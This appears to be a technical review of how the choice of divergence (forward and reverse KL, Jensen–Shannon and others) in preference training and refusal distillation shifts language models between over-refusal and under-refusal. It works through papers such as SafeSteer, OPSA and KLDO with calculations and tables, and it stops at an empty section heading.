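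Pipano and colleagues try to prevent displacement by changing the divergence. They prove that the f-DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that partial penalty, if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as both responses in the pair, the best model gives each of the two at most c times its reference probability, where c is the ratio at which f has its minimum. For reverse KL, with f(u) = u log u, c is 1/e, or about 0.37. They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at 1 or above, which they call displacement-resistant. They present this condition as necessary for preventing displacement but do not claim that it is sufficient.

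Whether a method meets this condition can depend on a choice of generator that has no effect on training. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f moves the minimum of f but changes neither the full divergence nor the f-DPO loss. The generator of reverse KL can also be written as u log u − u + 1, which has its minimum at 1 and yields the same DPO loss, so DPO passes or fails depending on which form is used. Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family already meet the condition with the generators that Wang and colleagues list.

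SquaredPO, the method that Pipano and colleagues built on this idea, may still work for a different reason. Its generator is ½(log u)², which is not convex, and its link function is (log u)/u. This is the DPO link with β divided by the response's own ratio, so the effective β rises as a response becomes less likely. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability and the rejected one falls to a fifth of its own, the two link values differ by about 8. With DPO, the rejected response would have to fall to about a three-thousandth of its reference probability to produce the same difference. SquaredPO can therefore satisfy the preference data with a much smaller change in probabilities, so less probability can shift to unintended responses.

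The experiments fit this account. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries and compared each method's summaries with those of the model before training. A figure below 50% means training made the summaries worse.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

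The preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in DPO's first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass, compared with 4.2% for SquaredPO.

Like other comparisons at equal β, these do not match the strength of the penalties. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings, such as β = 0.01, and did not tune them for SquaredPO. At the same β, SquaredPO's penalty is much stronger than DPO's when a response becomes rare, so DPO with a higher β might close part of the gap.

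SquaredPO's link function also has a peak at u = e, or about 2.7. Once a preferred refusal is 2.7 times as likely as it was in the reference model, making it more likely no longer lowers the loss. If the reference model rarely refuses, any further increase in refusals has to come from lowering the probability of the harmful answers in the data, and that probability may not go to refusals. Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO on summaries and general chat, but not on the pairs of similar refusals where DPO did the most damage in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

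## The view that forward and reverse KL pull a model towards different refusal errors

Training can also use a divergence to move a model towards a target instead of keeping it near its starting point. In safety training, the target is often a teacher model that refuses harmful requests, and the model being trained is the student. Forward KL is then KL(teacher ‖ student), and reverse KL is KL(student ‖ teacher).

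Forward KL is large if the student rarely gives a response that the teacher often gives. The student therefore has to cover everything the teacher does, so researchers call forward KL mode-covering, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses. Reverse KL is large if the student often gives a response that the teacher rarely gives. The student can keep reverse KL low by giving responses from only one of the teacher's modes, so researchers call it mode-seeking.

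Suppose a teacher refuses a prompt 60% of the time, answers it 39.9% of the time, and gives a hybrid response, which starts with a refusal and then answers anyway, 0.1% of the time. The student is too limited to copy this and can only become one of two models. The spread-out model refuses 40% of the time, answers 40% of the time, and gives the hybrid response 20% of the time. The concentrated model refuses 98% of the time and gives each of the other two responses 1% of the time.

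| Distance from the teacher | Spread-out student | Concentrated student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| Reverse KL | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out student, even though that student produces hybrids, because the concentrated student gives almost no probability to the teacher's answers. Reverse KL favours the concentrated student, but it would have favoured a student that almost always answers if the teacher had answered 60% of the time and refused 39.9%.

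Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about safety from this property. Fu and colleagues associate forward KL with "more aggressive suppression of harmful mass" and reverse KL with better preservation of helpful responses. By their reasoning, forward KL should reduce under-refusal but increase over-refusal. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) choose reverse KL because it suits convergence on "a single, explicit refusal mode", so by their reasoning reverse KL should reduce under-refusal better. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) test a variant that uses forward KL on benign prompts to keep the student close to its original behaviour, a purpose for which Fu and colleagues would use reverse KL.

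### Earlier losses that match a target

The argument is older than its use in safety training. Go and colleagues built a method called f-DPG that can minimise any f-divergence between a model π and a target t, using only text that the model itself generates. The gradient is

∇D_f(π, t) = E[f'(π(y)/t(y)) · ∇log π(y)]

with the expectation over the model's own outputs. This is the usual policy-gradient formula from reinforcement learning with −f' in place of the reward. Under forward KL, this "pseudo-reward" is t(y)/π(y), and its average is 1. Under reverse KL, it is log(t(y)/π(y)), apart from a constant that has no effect on the expected gradient.

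A text that is ten times as common in the target as in the model gets a reward of 10 under forward KL and 2.3 under reverse KL. A text that is a thousand times rarer in the target than in the model gets 0.001 under forward KL, only about 1 below the average, and −6.9 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore penalizes responses that the target almost never contains, such as a harmful answer when the teacher refuses, much more strongly than forward KL does. If the target excludes such responses completely, reverse KL is infinite for any model that might still produce one, so Go and colleagues could not use it for those targets.

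Go and colleagues compared the divergences on tasks such as positive sentiment, required words and factual summaries. Reverse KL scored high on the desired property but gave less varied text, forward KL did the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon offered a good compromise in every experiment. The differences remained as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In one test, the model could match the target because they had the same architecture. Variety under reverse KL still dropped early in training, but then recovered. Forward KL continued to lag, which they attribute to its noisy pseudo-rewards. That problem is smaller in token-by-token distillation, where the two models' next-token probabilities give the exact divergence.

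In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to preference training. They show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model, π*, but DPO minimises the forward KL from it while RLHF minimises the reverse KL. DPO therefore involves both directions, since its penalty for leaving the reference model is reverse KL but its loss matches π* by forward KL. They argue that if a model cannot represent π* exactly, DPO will make it spread its probability too widely, including over responses that are unlikely under π*.

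Their alternative, EXO, keeps reverse KL. For a preference pair, let s be the probability that the model's implicit reward assigns to the chosen response being preferred, which is the σ(…) term in the DPO loss. The data say that this probability should be 1 − ε for some small ε. The two losses are then

DPO: −log s, in the limit as ε goes to 0

EXO: s log(s/(1 − ε)) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/ε)

EXO needs a positive ε because its loss is infinite at zero. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows any f-divergence in place of KL, with DPO and EXO as special cases. It swaps the names used here, calling DPO's loss "reverse KL" and EXO's "forward KL". In its experiments on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before preference training 58.0% of the time for DPO, 73.0% for EXO and 80.5% for the best f-PO version.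 The best version used an alpha-divergence with α = 0.1, which is close to what this report calls reverse KL. These results support mode-seeking losses for general quality, but they don't include refusal rates.

### How OPSA and SafeSteer use a refusing teacher

The two safety methods use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates a response and, at every token, training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher that is given the same text so far. Both methods build the teacher from the student's starting model, so neither needs a larger model.

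In OPSA, Fu and colleagues' method, the teacher depends on an added instruction to refuse. Simply asking for a refusal may not produce one, so they had GPT-5.5 write 30 versions of the instruction and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts on which it turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. The best version's rate was between 54% and 78%, depending on the model. The published loss is forward KL, but the main experiments used an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, partly because Fu and colleagues wanted to treat safety and helpfulness equally.

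SafeSteer builds its teacher by changing the model's activations instead of giving it an instruction. Li and colleagues compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts, extract a direction associated with refusal, and add it to the activations at one layer for every token. The resulting teacher refuses almost everything. Across four models, it refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. Li and colleagues therefore train the student only on harmful prompts, and use just 100 of them.

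They also restrict the loss to a set S of 50 "safety tokens". To find these, they look for tokens that the steered teacher makes much more likely than the original model does, and count how often each one ranks near the top. With p(v) for the student's probability of token v and t(v) for the teacher's, the loss at each position is

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/t(v)), summed over the tokens in S

Restricting reverse KL to 50 tokens changes where the loss is lowest. A full KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the teacher, but each term of this partial sum is lowest when p(v) is t(v)/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. The factor 1/e also appeared in Pipano and colleagues' analysis of partial penalties, for the same reason. If forward KL is used on the same 50 tokens instead, the loss keeps falling until the student puts all its probability on them, so switching direction changes the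 optimum as well as how training approaches it.

Li and colleagues tested a forward KL version and found lower scores in mathematics and coding. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the average fell from 53.8 to 49.5. They take this as confirmation that mode-seeking suits refusal training. But they report no refusal or attack success rates for that version, and if it kept the restriction to 50 tokens, the lower scores could come from crowding out ordinary words. The experiment is a reason to prefer reverse KL within SafeSteer, but it doesn't show which direction produces fewer refusal errors.

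### The gradient at the first response token

The direction of KL should matter most at the start of a response, because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between a teacher told to refuse and the original Qwen3-0.6B on 500 responses to harmful prompts. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

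A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent on the two divergences changes the logit of token v in proportion to

Forward KL: t(v) − p(v)

Reverse KL: p(v) · [KL(p ‖ t) − log(p(v)/t(v))]

The reverse KL expression has the student's probability as a factor, so if the student almost never begins with "Sorry", reverse KL barely raises the logit of "Sorry", however strongly the teacher favours it.

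The effect on refusals is easier to see with all first tokens lumped into two groups, those that open a refusal and those that open an answer. Write p for the student's probability of refusing and t for the teacher's. The push on the student's log-odds of refusing is then

Forward KL: t − p

Reverse KL: p(1 − p) · [log-odds(t) − log-odds(p)]

In the table, a positive number is a push towards refusing.

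| Prompt | Student refuses | Teacher refuses | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 1% | 99% | +0.98 | +0.09 |
| Harmful | 50% | 99% | +0.49 | +1.15 |
| Benign | 10% | 1% | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Benign | 10% | 0.01% | −0.10 | −0.63 |

When the student initially complies almost every time, forward KL pushes it towards refusal about eleven times as hard as reverse KL does. This may be the best argument for the view of Fu and colleagues. Reverse KL penalises harmful answers more heavily when the teacher rarely gives them, but its gradient is weak while the student rarely refuses. The smallest model Fu and colleagues trained initially complied with most harmful prompts, so forward KL had an early advantage. That advantage is in speed, because both gradients are zero at the same point, p = t.

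The absolute size of a push also matters less than it seems from the table, because Fu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. The relative size of the pushes from different prompts matters more. Under forward KL, the prompts with the largest gap in probability dominate, whereas under reverse KL the dominant prompts are those on which the student is undecided and the teacher is very confident.

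Evidence from the first token also weakens the argument for a single refusal mode. When Li and colleagues selected safety tokens from the first position only, they found several refusal openers, including "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". A student that concentrates probability on one of these openers will refuse in less varied words, but it won't refuse more often. Mode-seeking can change the refusal rate only if it shifts probability between refusals and answers.

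### One refusal probability for two prompts

Refusals and answers do compete if the student cannot tell a harmful prompt from a benign look-alike. Suppose the student must use one refusal probability, p, for both prompts, while the teacher can distinguish them, and that the two prompts appear equally often in training. At the p that minimizes the average loss, the gradients from the two prompts cancel.

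Under forward KL, the push from each prompt is the difference between the teacher's refusal probability and the student's, p. The two pushes cancel when p is the average of the teacher's two refusal probabilities. Under reverse KL, each push is the difference between the teacher's and student's log-odds of refusal, multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for both prompts, so the pushes cancel when the student's log-odds are the average of the teacher's.

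If a teacher refuses the harmful prompt 99% of the time and the benign one 10% of the time, its average refusal probability is 54.5%. Its log-odds of refusal are 4.60 and −2.20, which average to 1.20, or a probability of 76.8%. A second teacher refuses the harmful prompt 90% of the time and the benign one 0.1% of the time. Its average refusal probability is 45%, but its log-odds are 2.20 and −6.91, which average to −2.35, or a probability of 8.7%.

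Jensen–Shannon has no such simple average, so its figures below come from solving for the point where its pushes cancel. The table also includes OPSA's equal mix of forward and reverse KL.

| Teacher's refusal rates (harmful, benign) | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Equal mix | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99%, 10% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| 90%, 0.1% | 45% | 41.6% | 23.7% | 8.7% |

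Each figure is the student's over-refusal rate, and 100% minus the figure is its under-refusal rate. Switching from forward to reverse KL raises over-refusal by 22 points with the first teacher and lowers it by 36 points with the second. Jensen–Shannon gives rates close to those of forward KL with both teachers.

Under reverse KL, the student leans towards the behaviour in which the teacher is more confident. The first teacher gives a higher probability to refusing the harmful prompt than to answering the benign one, so the student leans towards refusing. The second teacher's probabilities are the other way round, so the student leans towards answering. The direction of KL alone therefore does not determine which error grows. This is an inference from a two-prompt calculation, and none of the papers discussed here tests it directly. If it holds, Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues could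 both be right about their own teachers and wrong about refusal training in general.

Confidence in this sense can be hard to measure. If the second teacher refused the benign prompt 0.01% of the time instead of 0.1%, the student's refusal rate would fall from 8.7% to 2.9% under reverse KL but would hardly change under forward KL. Researchers cannot distinguish a teacher that refuses 0.01% of the time from one that refuses 0.1% of the time by counting refusals on a few hundred prompts, so they would have to read the teacher's next-token probabilities directly.

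The way the student generates text can hide or exaggerate the difference. Fu and colleagues measured refusals with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If each group in the example is a single token, students with refusal probabilities of 54.5% and 76.8% will both refuse every time under greedy decoding. In each row of the table, all four students are on the same side of 50%, so they would behave identically.

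The mix of prompts can break this tie. With the first teacher and two benign prompts for every harmful one, the refusal probability is 39.7% under forward KL and 51.7% under reverse KL, so with greedy decoding the forward-KL student answers everything and the reverse-KL student refuses everything. With the second teacher and two harmful prompts for every benign one, the probability is 60.0% under forward KL and 30.2% under reverse KL, so the forward-KL student refuses everything and the reverse-KL student answers everything.

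### When the student can separate the prompts

If the student can give each prompt its own refusal probability, it can copy the teacher, so the choice of divergence doesn't change which student is best. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a related result for three losses on preference data: a likelihood loss similar to DPO, a distillation loss and a reverse KL loss. All three lead to the target if it is among the models that training can produce and the data cover its responses well enough. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of preference pairs. The direction of KL can still affect how quickly the student approaches the teacher, and therefore its refusal probabilities when training stops.

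Real students probably fall between these two cases. Suppose the student can partly separate the prompts, but its odds of refusing the harmful one can be at most about 20 times its odds of refusing the benign one (a difference of 3 in log-odds). Both teachers have a larger gap than that, so the student still can't match either teacher on both prompts.

| Teacher's refusal rates (harmful, benign) | Student under forward KL | Student under reverse KL |
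| --- | --- | --- |
| 99%, 10% | 85.8%, 23.2% | 88.7%, 28.1% |
| 90%, 0.1% | 76.3%, 13.8% | 65.3%, 8.6% |

Reverse KL still raises refusals with the first teacher and lowers them with the second. But it now changes over-refusal by only about five points with each teacher, compared with 22 and 36 points when the student could not separate the prompts at all. A five-point difference would be hard to detect on over-refusal benchmarks with 210 or 250 prompts.

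SafeSteer's students separate ordinary benign prompts from harmful ones well. Although their teacher refused nearly all of the 805 harmless instructions, the students refused only 1.2% to 4.0% of them, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. The students were not trained on any benign prompts, so the separation must come from what the models already represented, from the restricted loss or from the short training. However, the test is easy because few of those instructions resemble harmful requests.

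OPSA's results on harder prompts suggest that separation is incomplete. Fu and colleagues compared three refusal instructions of different strengths, given to the teacher only on harmful prompts. They report that stronger instructions reduced harmful responses without a matching increase in over-refusal. But in their detailed figures, Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's benign prompts rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest, averaged over four mixes of training data. On Qwen3-1.7B it rose from zero to 19.0%. The rates varied widely between data mixes, but strengthening the teacher's instruction on harmful prompts apparently made these students also refuse benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

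## The view that a better divergence reduces both errors by separating harmful from benign requests

A model that cannot distinguish harmful prompts from benign look-alikes can reduce one refusal error only by increasing the other. If it learned to distinguish them, both errors could fall. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that models do learn this from preference training, and that they learn it better with some methods than with others. The divergence in their theory is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the data.

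### Preference losses as estimates of a divergence

Write P for the distribution of chosen responses and Q for the distribution of rejected ones. Nobody knows the probability of a whole response under either, but a result called the variational formula needs only samples:

D_f(P, Q) = max over T of { E_P[T(y)] − E_Q[f*(T(y))] }, where f*(s) = max over t of { st − f(t) }

T is any function that gives each response a score. For a response y with P(y)/Q(y) = R, the definition of f* implies that RT − f*(T) is at most f(R) for every score T, with equality when T is the slope f'(R). Averaging over Q gives the formula. An algorithm can therefore estimate the divergence by adjusting the scores until the expression in braces stops increasing.

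In preference training, the score comes from the language model itself, through DPO's implicit reward, r = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The general loss in *f-GRPO and Beyond* is

L = −E_chosen[g(r)] + E_rejected[f*(g(r))]

where g is an increasing function that keeps the scores in the range where f* is finite. If training could set r freely for every response, the lowest possible loss would be −D_f(P, Q).

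Substituting each f and g from that paper gives the table below, which leaves out constants. The last two columns show how strongly gradient descent increases r on a chosen response and decreases it on a rejected one.

| Divergence | Loss on chosen | Loss on rejected | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | −r | exp(r − 1) | 1 | exp(r − 1) |
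| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | exp(−r) | r | exp(−r) | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log σ(r) | −log σ(−r) | σ(−r) | σ(r) |
| Hellinger | exp(−r) | exp(r) | exp(−r) | exp(r) |
| Chi-squared | −r | r + r²/4 | 1 | 1 + r/2 |
| Total variation | −½σ(r) | ½σ(r) | ½σ(r)σ(−r) | ½σ(r)σ(−r) |

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) is one of several existing methods that fit this pattern. It learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. With equal weights on the two labels, *DSTC* (2024) gives the loss as 1 − σ(r − z) for a chosen response and σ(r − z) for a rejected one. The reference point z depends on the average KL between the trained model and the reference model. The average loss on chosen responses plus the average loss on rejected responses is at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of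 responses.

BCO (binary classifier optimization) treats r as the log-odds that a response is a chosen one, as in logistic regression. Its lowest loss is log 4 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. KLDO, which Haldar and colleagues introduced, estimates KL(chosen ‖ rejected). Its loss is the Donsker–Varadhan form, −E_chosen[r] + log E_rejected[exp(r)]. Adding to r the constant that most lowers the loss in the first row of the table gives the same expression.

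DPO doesn't fit the table because its loss depends only on the difference between the two values of r, so Haldar and colleagues assign it a divergence of its own. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) calls losses like DPO's "entangled" and those with a separate term for each response, like KTO's, "disentangled". Haldar and colleagues also extend the theory to RLHF. This requires a separate argument because, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions.

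### Which training examples dominate

Under KL(chosen ‖ rejected), every chosen response gets the same push, and the rejected responses that have gained probability dominate the gradient. The push on a rejected response is 7.4 at r = 3 and 0.02 at r = −3. KL(rejected ‖ chosen) instead pushes every rejected response equally, and the chosen responses that have lost probability dominate, with a push of 20 at r = −3. Under Hellinger, the push is exponential for both chosen and rejected responses, so a few bad examples of either kind can dominate the gradient.

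Jensen–Shannon also pushes hardest on mistakes, but its push never exceeds 1. Total variation pushes hardest on undecided examples near r = 0 and as little on bad mistakes as on solved cases. Chi-squared increases the push on rejected responses only linearly. Below r = −2 that push changes sign, and training starts making the rejected response more likely again. With β = 0.1, the value in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, this happens only when the response is about half a billion times less likely than in the reference model.

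Separate terms also give most of these losses some protection against likelihood displacement. Suppose r falls to −3 on the chosen response and to −9 on the rejected one, so that both have lost probability. DPO's loss drops from 0.69 to 0.002 because the gap between them has widened. The losses for both directions of KL, Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared all rise above their starting values, so training on them would discourage this change. The total variation loss falls slightly. The protection is weakest at the start, when r is 0 everywhere and every loss except KL(chosen ‖ rejected) pushes equally hard on the two responses, as DPO does.

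*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous conference submission, tests such a remedy. It replaces DPO's loss with one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which raises the chosen response's probability until r reaches log 2 and lowers it beyond that. Chosen responses lost less probability late in training, and the method matched or beat others on reasoning and mathematics, but the tests did not cover refusals.

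The explanation in that paper conflicts with the theory behind KLDO. The paper derives DPO from a Donsker–Varadhan estimate of mutual information and attributes DPO's failures to that estimate, whereas Haldar and colleagues use a Donsker–Varadhan estimate to improve on DPO. Both derivations can be valid, because the first replaces averages with a single chosen and a single rejected sample. But if they are, we can't predict how a loss will behave from the name of its divergence, and we have to look at how the loss pushes the probabilities of responses up or down.

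### Does it matter that DPO's divergence saturates?

The main theoretical argument against DPO in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* is that DPO's divergence saturates. Once chosen and rejected responses differ a lot, making them differ more hardly changes the divergence. The table shows this for a single harmful prompt. The DPO column is log 2 minus the lowest loss DPO can reach when the two responses in each pair are independent.

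| Share of refusals (chosen, rejected) | DPO | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | KL(chosen ‖ rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 40% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.76 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 4.50 |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 6.89 |

DPO's divergence does level off, but so do the divergences for KTO and BCO. More importantly, the size of the divergence does not determine which model minimises the loss. Haldar and colleagues call a method alignment-consistent if its best model shifts probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen ones. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, the best model has the form

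π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(h(R)/β)

where R is again P(y)/Q(y) and h never decreases as R grows. For KL(rejected ‖ chosen) and Jensen–Shannon, h is log R. For KL(chosen ‖ rejected) it is log R + 1, and the extra 1 cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. For Hellinger it is ½ log R, and for chi-squared 2(R − 1). Total variation gives an all-or-nothing rule that favours any response with R above 1.

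DPO has a solution of the same form, with h = log R, if the two responses in each pair are independent. In a pair of y and y′, the odds that y is the chosen response are then R(y)/R(y′), which is the kind of preference DPO assumes. So in theory, the saturating loss and the unbounded one lead to the same model.

In practice they differ a little, because r can take any value on any response in the proof, while a real model's probabilities must sum to one. Making refusals more likely therefore makes answers less likely, so the two values of r can't change independently. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt 10% of the time, 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones are refusals, and β is 1. The second column of figures comes from minimising each loss directly, with probabilities that sum to one.

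| Loss | Refusal rate by the formula | Refusal rate of the actual best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 64% | 64% |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | 64% | 72% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 64% | 73% |
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 64% | 77% |
| Chi-squared | 99.5% | 83% |
| Hellinger | 31% | 24% |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% |

The low figure for Hellinger is weak evidence about the divergence itself. Its h is half as large, so by the formula, halving β would bring it level with DPO. A comparison at equal β partly compares training strength, as it did with the penalties for leaving the reference model.

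Even these differences nearly vanish if the data are clean. When every chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and every rejected one is an answer, P and Q do not overlap. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are then at their maximum and both KL divergences are infinite, whatever the model does. Under almost every loss in the table, the ideal model always refuses that prompt. Chi-squared stops just short of this, at the point where its push on the rejected response reverses. The divergences then differ in how far and how evenly the model has moved when training ends. *f-GRPO and Beyond* acknowledges that divergences may differ in their training dynamics on finite data, and does not try to identify a best one.

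Das and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a divergence based on the overlap, shift, tails and smoothness of the distributions. The rule selects Jensen–Shannon when overlap is low and the tails are light, and KL when no other condition applies. Compliance–refusal data have very low overlap, so the rule may well not select KL, the divergence that KLDO uses.

### Why compliance–refusal data should separate prompts

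The second theorem connects alignment consistency, which concerns responses, to the claim about separation, which concerns prompts. According to Haldar and colleagues, a model trained to the optimum implicitly classifies prompts as safe or harmful, and more contrastive data improve the classification. Intuitively, the model must choose between refusing and answering at about the first token of the response. If the right choice depends on whether the prompt is harmful, the model's hidden state must contain that information by the end of the prompt.

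Ordinary preference data make this less necessary. Their pairs for harmful prompts may look the same as in compliance–refusal data, but for a benign prompt both responses are usually answers, one better than the other. Suppose the shares of refusals are as follows, with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts:

| Data | Harmful prompts (chosen, rejected) | Benign prompts (chosen, rejected) | All prompts together (chosen, rejected) |
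| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance–refusal | 95%, 5% | 5%, 95% | 50%, 50% |
| Ordinary preference | 95%, 5% | 2%, 4% | 48.5%, 4.5% |

In the compliance–refusal data, refusals are as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, so a model that ignores whether a prompt is harmful gains nothing by refusing more or less often. It can lower the loss only by learning to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. In the ordinary preference data, the odds of a refusal are 20 times higher among chosen responses than among rejected ones. The same model can then lower the loss a great deal by refusing all prompts more often, which reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal.

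The reported experiments agree with the theory on the main points. Haldar and colleagues found that every alignment method increased the separation between safe and harmful prompts, by different amounts. Compliance–refusal data produced more separation and better safety than ordinary preference data. KLDO performed competitively on tests of robustness and general usefulness. Across models, greater separation was associated with a lower attack success rate at a statistically significant level.

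That correlation is weaker support for the view than it seems, because attack success measures only under-refusal. Training harder could also increase separation and reduce attack success without one causing the other. The comparison between the two kinds of data is better evidence, but it supports a choice of data rather than of divergence.

### Chosen and rejected are not the same as refusing and complying

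KL(chosen ‖ rejected) distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, regardless of whether they are refusals or answers. In balanced compliance–refusal data, the rejected responses include harmful answers and needless refusals in equal numbers, so strongly lowering the probability of rejected responses can reduce both errors. If the data contain only harmful prompts, every rejected response is a harmful answer, and the loss doesn't discourage needless refusals.

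Even with balanced data, the reference model can skew the result, because r measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. A harmful answer that the reference model gave 99% of the time can hardly become more likely, but a needless refusal that it gave 1% of the time can become many times more likely. Some divergences respond strongly to such large increases.

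Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt and a benign prompt 1% of the time each. Partway through training, the model refuses the harmful prompt 50% of the time and the benign one 20%. With clean data and β = 1, each loss pushes the log-odds of refusing up on the harmful prompt and down on the benign one. The table gives the sizes of these pushes.

| Divergence | Push towards answering the benign prompt | Push towards refusing the harmful prompt | Ratio |
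| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hellinger | 16.2 | 0.26 | 62 |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | 6.1 | 0.59 | 10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.87 | 0.18 | 4.9 |
| Chi-squared | 2.2 | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 1.0 | 0.51 | 2.1 |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.7 |

At this point in training, Hellinger and KL(chosen ‖ rejected) push mainly against the new over-refusal, although the model still answers half of the harmful prompts. KL(rejected ‖ chosen) pushes more evenly against both errors, and total variation pushes harder on the harmful prompt. If a model can only partly separate the two prompts, these ratios should affect which error remains when training stops. This is a prediction from the gradients, not an experimental result. It reverses for a reference model that refuses 99% of both prompts and is now learning to answer, where the same losses would push mainly against new harmful answers.

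The choice of divergence can shift the balance between over-refusal and under-refusal, as well as affect how well the model separates harmful from benign requests. A divergence that improves separation reduces both errors only if the improvement is larger than the shift.

### Separation and the refusal threshold

To measure separation, Haldar and colleagues compare the model's hidden states at the last token of safe and harmful prompts. Each kind of prompt forms a cluster, and the Bhattacharyya distance measures how little the clusters overlap. If a and b are the two distributions of hidden states, the distance is

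D_B = −log Σ √(a(v) · b(v))

summed over all hidden states v, or integrated if they are continuous. It is 0 for identical clusters and infinite for clusters with no overlap. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it equals d²/8, where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

By this measure, models separate harmful from safe prompts quite well even before safety training. *f-GRPO and Beyond* reports a distance of 2.48 for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 1.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the clusters were normally distributed with equal spread, their centres would be about 4.5 and 3.0 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would misclassify 1.3% of prompts for the larger model and 6.4% for the smaller one. Safety training therefore also has to make models act on a distinction they already largely represent.

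To act on this separation, a model needs a threshold between the clusters beyond which it refuses. The Bhattacharyya distance (D_B) does not depend on where that threshold lies, but it does depend on which benign prompts are measured. Suppose ordinary benign prompts and harmful prompts form normal clusters 8 standard deviations apart, which gives a D_B of 8. Benign look-alikes, such as those in XSTest, form a third cluster only 2 standard deviations from the centre of the harmful one.

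| Distance of the threshold from the ordinary benign centre | Ordinary benign prompts refused | Look-alikes refused | Harmful prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (halfway to the harmful centre) | under 0.01% | 97.7% | under 0.01% |
| 7 | under 0.01% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 84.1% |

Separation is the same in every row. The halfway threshold makes almost no errors on the prompts used to measure separation, yet the model refuses nearly every look-alike. No threshold makes both errors small on look-alikes and harmful prompts, because the two clusters overlap. To reduce both errors, training would have to move the look-alikes away from the harmful prompts, and the distance between harmful prompts and ordinary benign ones does not show whether this has happened.

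Attack results also suggest that factors other than separation matter a good deal. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, KL(chosen ‖ rejected) and chi-squared produced almost the same separation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13.0 and 12.8, but one kind of attack succeeded 54% of the time against the KL model and 14% against the chi-squared model. Clusters that far apart hardly overlap, so the difference in attack success probably comes from where the threshold is or how far the attack moves a prompt's hidden state.

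Greater separation may even make refusals easier to remove. Im and Li, in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found that DPO made the model's embeddings more distinguishable but also left it more vulnerable to misalignment. In their analysis, a model learns faster from preferences when its embeddings are more distinguishable. This speedup would apply equally to preferences for harmful answers and preferences for refusals.

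## The view that data and shared gradients matter more than the divergence

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on a harmful prompt also changes how the model answers benign ones. If this side effect causes most over-refusal, the choice of training examples should matter more than the divergence. Supporting evidence comes from an analysis of gradients and from experiments that changed the data but kept the loss the same.

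### How a harmful prompt affects a benign one

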